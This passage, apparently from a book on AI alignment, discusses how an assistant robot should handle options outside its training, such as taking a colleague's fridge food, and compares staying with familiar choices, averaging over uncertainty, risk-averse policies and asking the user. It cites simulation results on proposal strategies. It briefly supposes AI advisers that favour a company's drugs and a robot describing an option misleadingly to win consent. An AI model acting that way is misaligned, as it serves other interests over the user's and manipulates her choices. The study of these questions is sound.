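Suppose the best restaurant is worth 3 to Sally, and taking the fridge food is worth 5 if she doesn't mind whose it is and −45 if she does. The robot can choose only among the restaurants. It can also apply its learned reward function to the fridge food, either by leaving out the ownership feature or by averaging over its uncertainty about whether she minds. Or it can suggest the fridge food and do what she says, which lowers the result by 0.5 because asking takes her time and irritates her. The table gives the average result of each approach for two prior probabilities that she would mind.

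| What the robot does | 2% chance that she minds | 10% chance that she minds |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to restaurants | 3 | 3 |
| Leaves out ownership and takes the food | 4 | 0 |
| Takes the food only if that is better on average | 4 | 3 |
| Proposes it and follows her answer | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Keeping to familiar actions is safe here, and little is lost by it. In the earlier example, the tenant would lose her home under the same policy, because she never considers sending the form to the court. A robot that averages over its uncertainty does better, but whether it takes the food depends entirely on a prior that was never tested against Sally's behaviour.

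A more cautious way to extend the reward is to avoid options that could be terrible under some plausible weight. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes the risk-averse policy in *Inverse Reward Design* as a way to handle states that a robot never met in training. That policy would keep the robot away from both the lava and the fridge. But a robot that plans for the worst case will also turn down a new café with an unfamiliar way of cooking, and it would do no better in the table than a robot that keeps to restaurants.

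Asking is the best choice here because Sally can judge the proposal in a second and her answer is reliable. Zhu and colleagues simulated the harder case, in which users refuse proposals that are difficult to judge. The user's task began with two steps that suited everyone and then split into four branches, only one of which led to what she wanted. The assistant could make five proposals. An assistant that looked two proposals ahead and considered what it would learn from each answer reached her goal in 51.5 per cent of 200 runs. An assistant that also learned about her, but always made the proposal with the best immediate prospects, reached it in 21.5 per cent. One that knew her preferences and limits from the start reached it in 99 per cent.

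In a second task, the assistant could go straight to one of two good outcomes or first make a less attractive proposal to find out which outcome the user preferred. An assistant that planned ahead always made the proposal first and reached the user's favourite in 81.5 per cent of runs, compared with 55 per cent for a short-sighted assistant. The average value to the user rose only from 4.5 to 4.7, because the second choice was nearly as good. In the first task, planning ahead gave no advantage when proposals were easier to judge. All the users were simulated and followed the formula that the assistant assumed, so these results show how much the method can help when its model of people is right.

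An adviser with its own interests may propose options that serve them. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems, each of which prefers better treatments but also favours one company's drugs. They prove that competition between the systems can leave her almost as well off as a perfectly aligned adviser would, provided that some weighted combination of the systems' aims is close to her own. One version of the result, which needs further assumptions, holds even if she makes the random mistakes of the Boltzmann choice model. But the doctor starts with the full list of treatments and needs advice only about which is best. The proofs don't cover a treatment that she has never heard of and that none of the systems has a reason to mention.

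How the robot describes the option also matters. If it offers Sally "a free lunch from down the corridor", she will probably accept, but that won't be evidence that she is willing to eat a colleague's food. To learn the weight that cancelled out, the robot has to tell her whose lunch it is.
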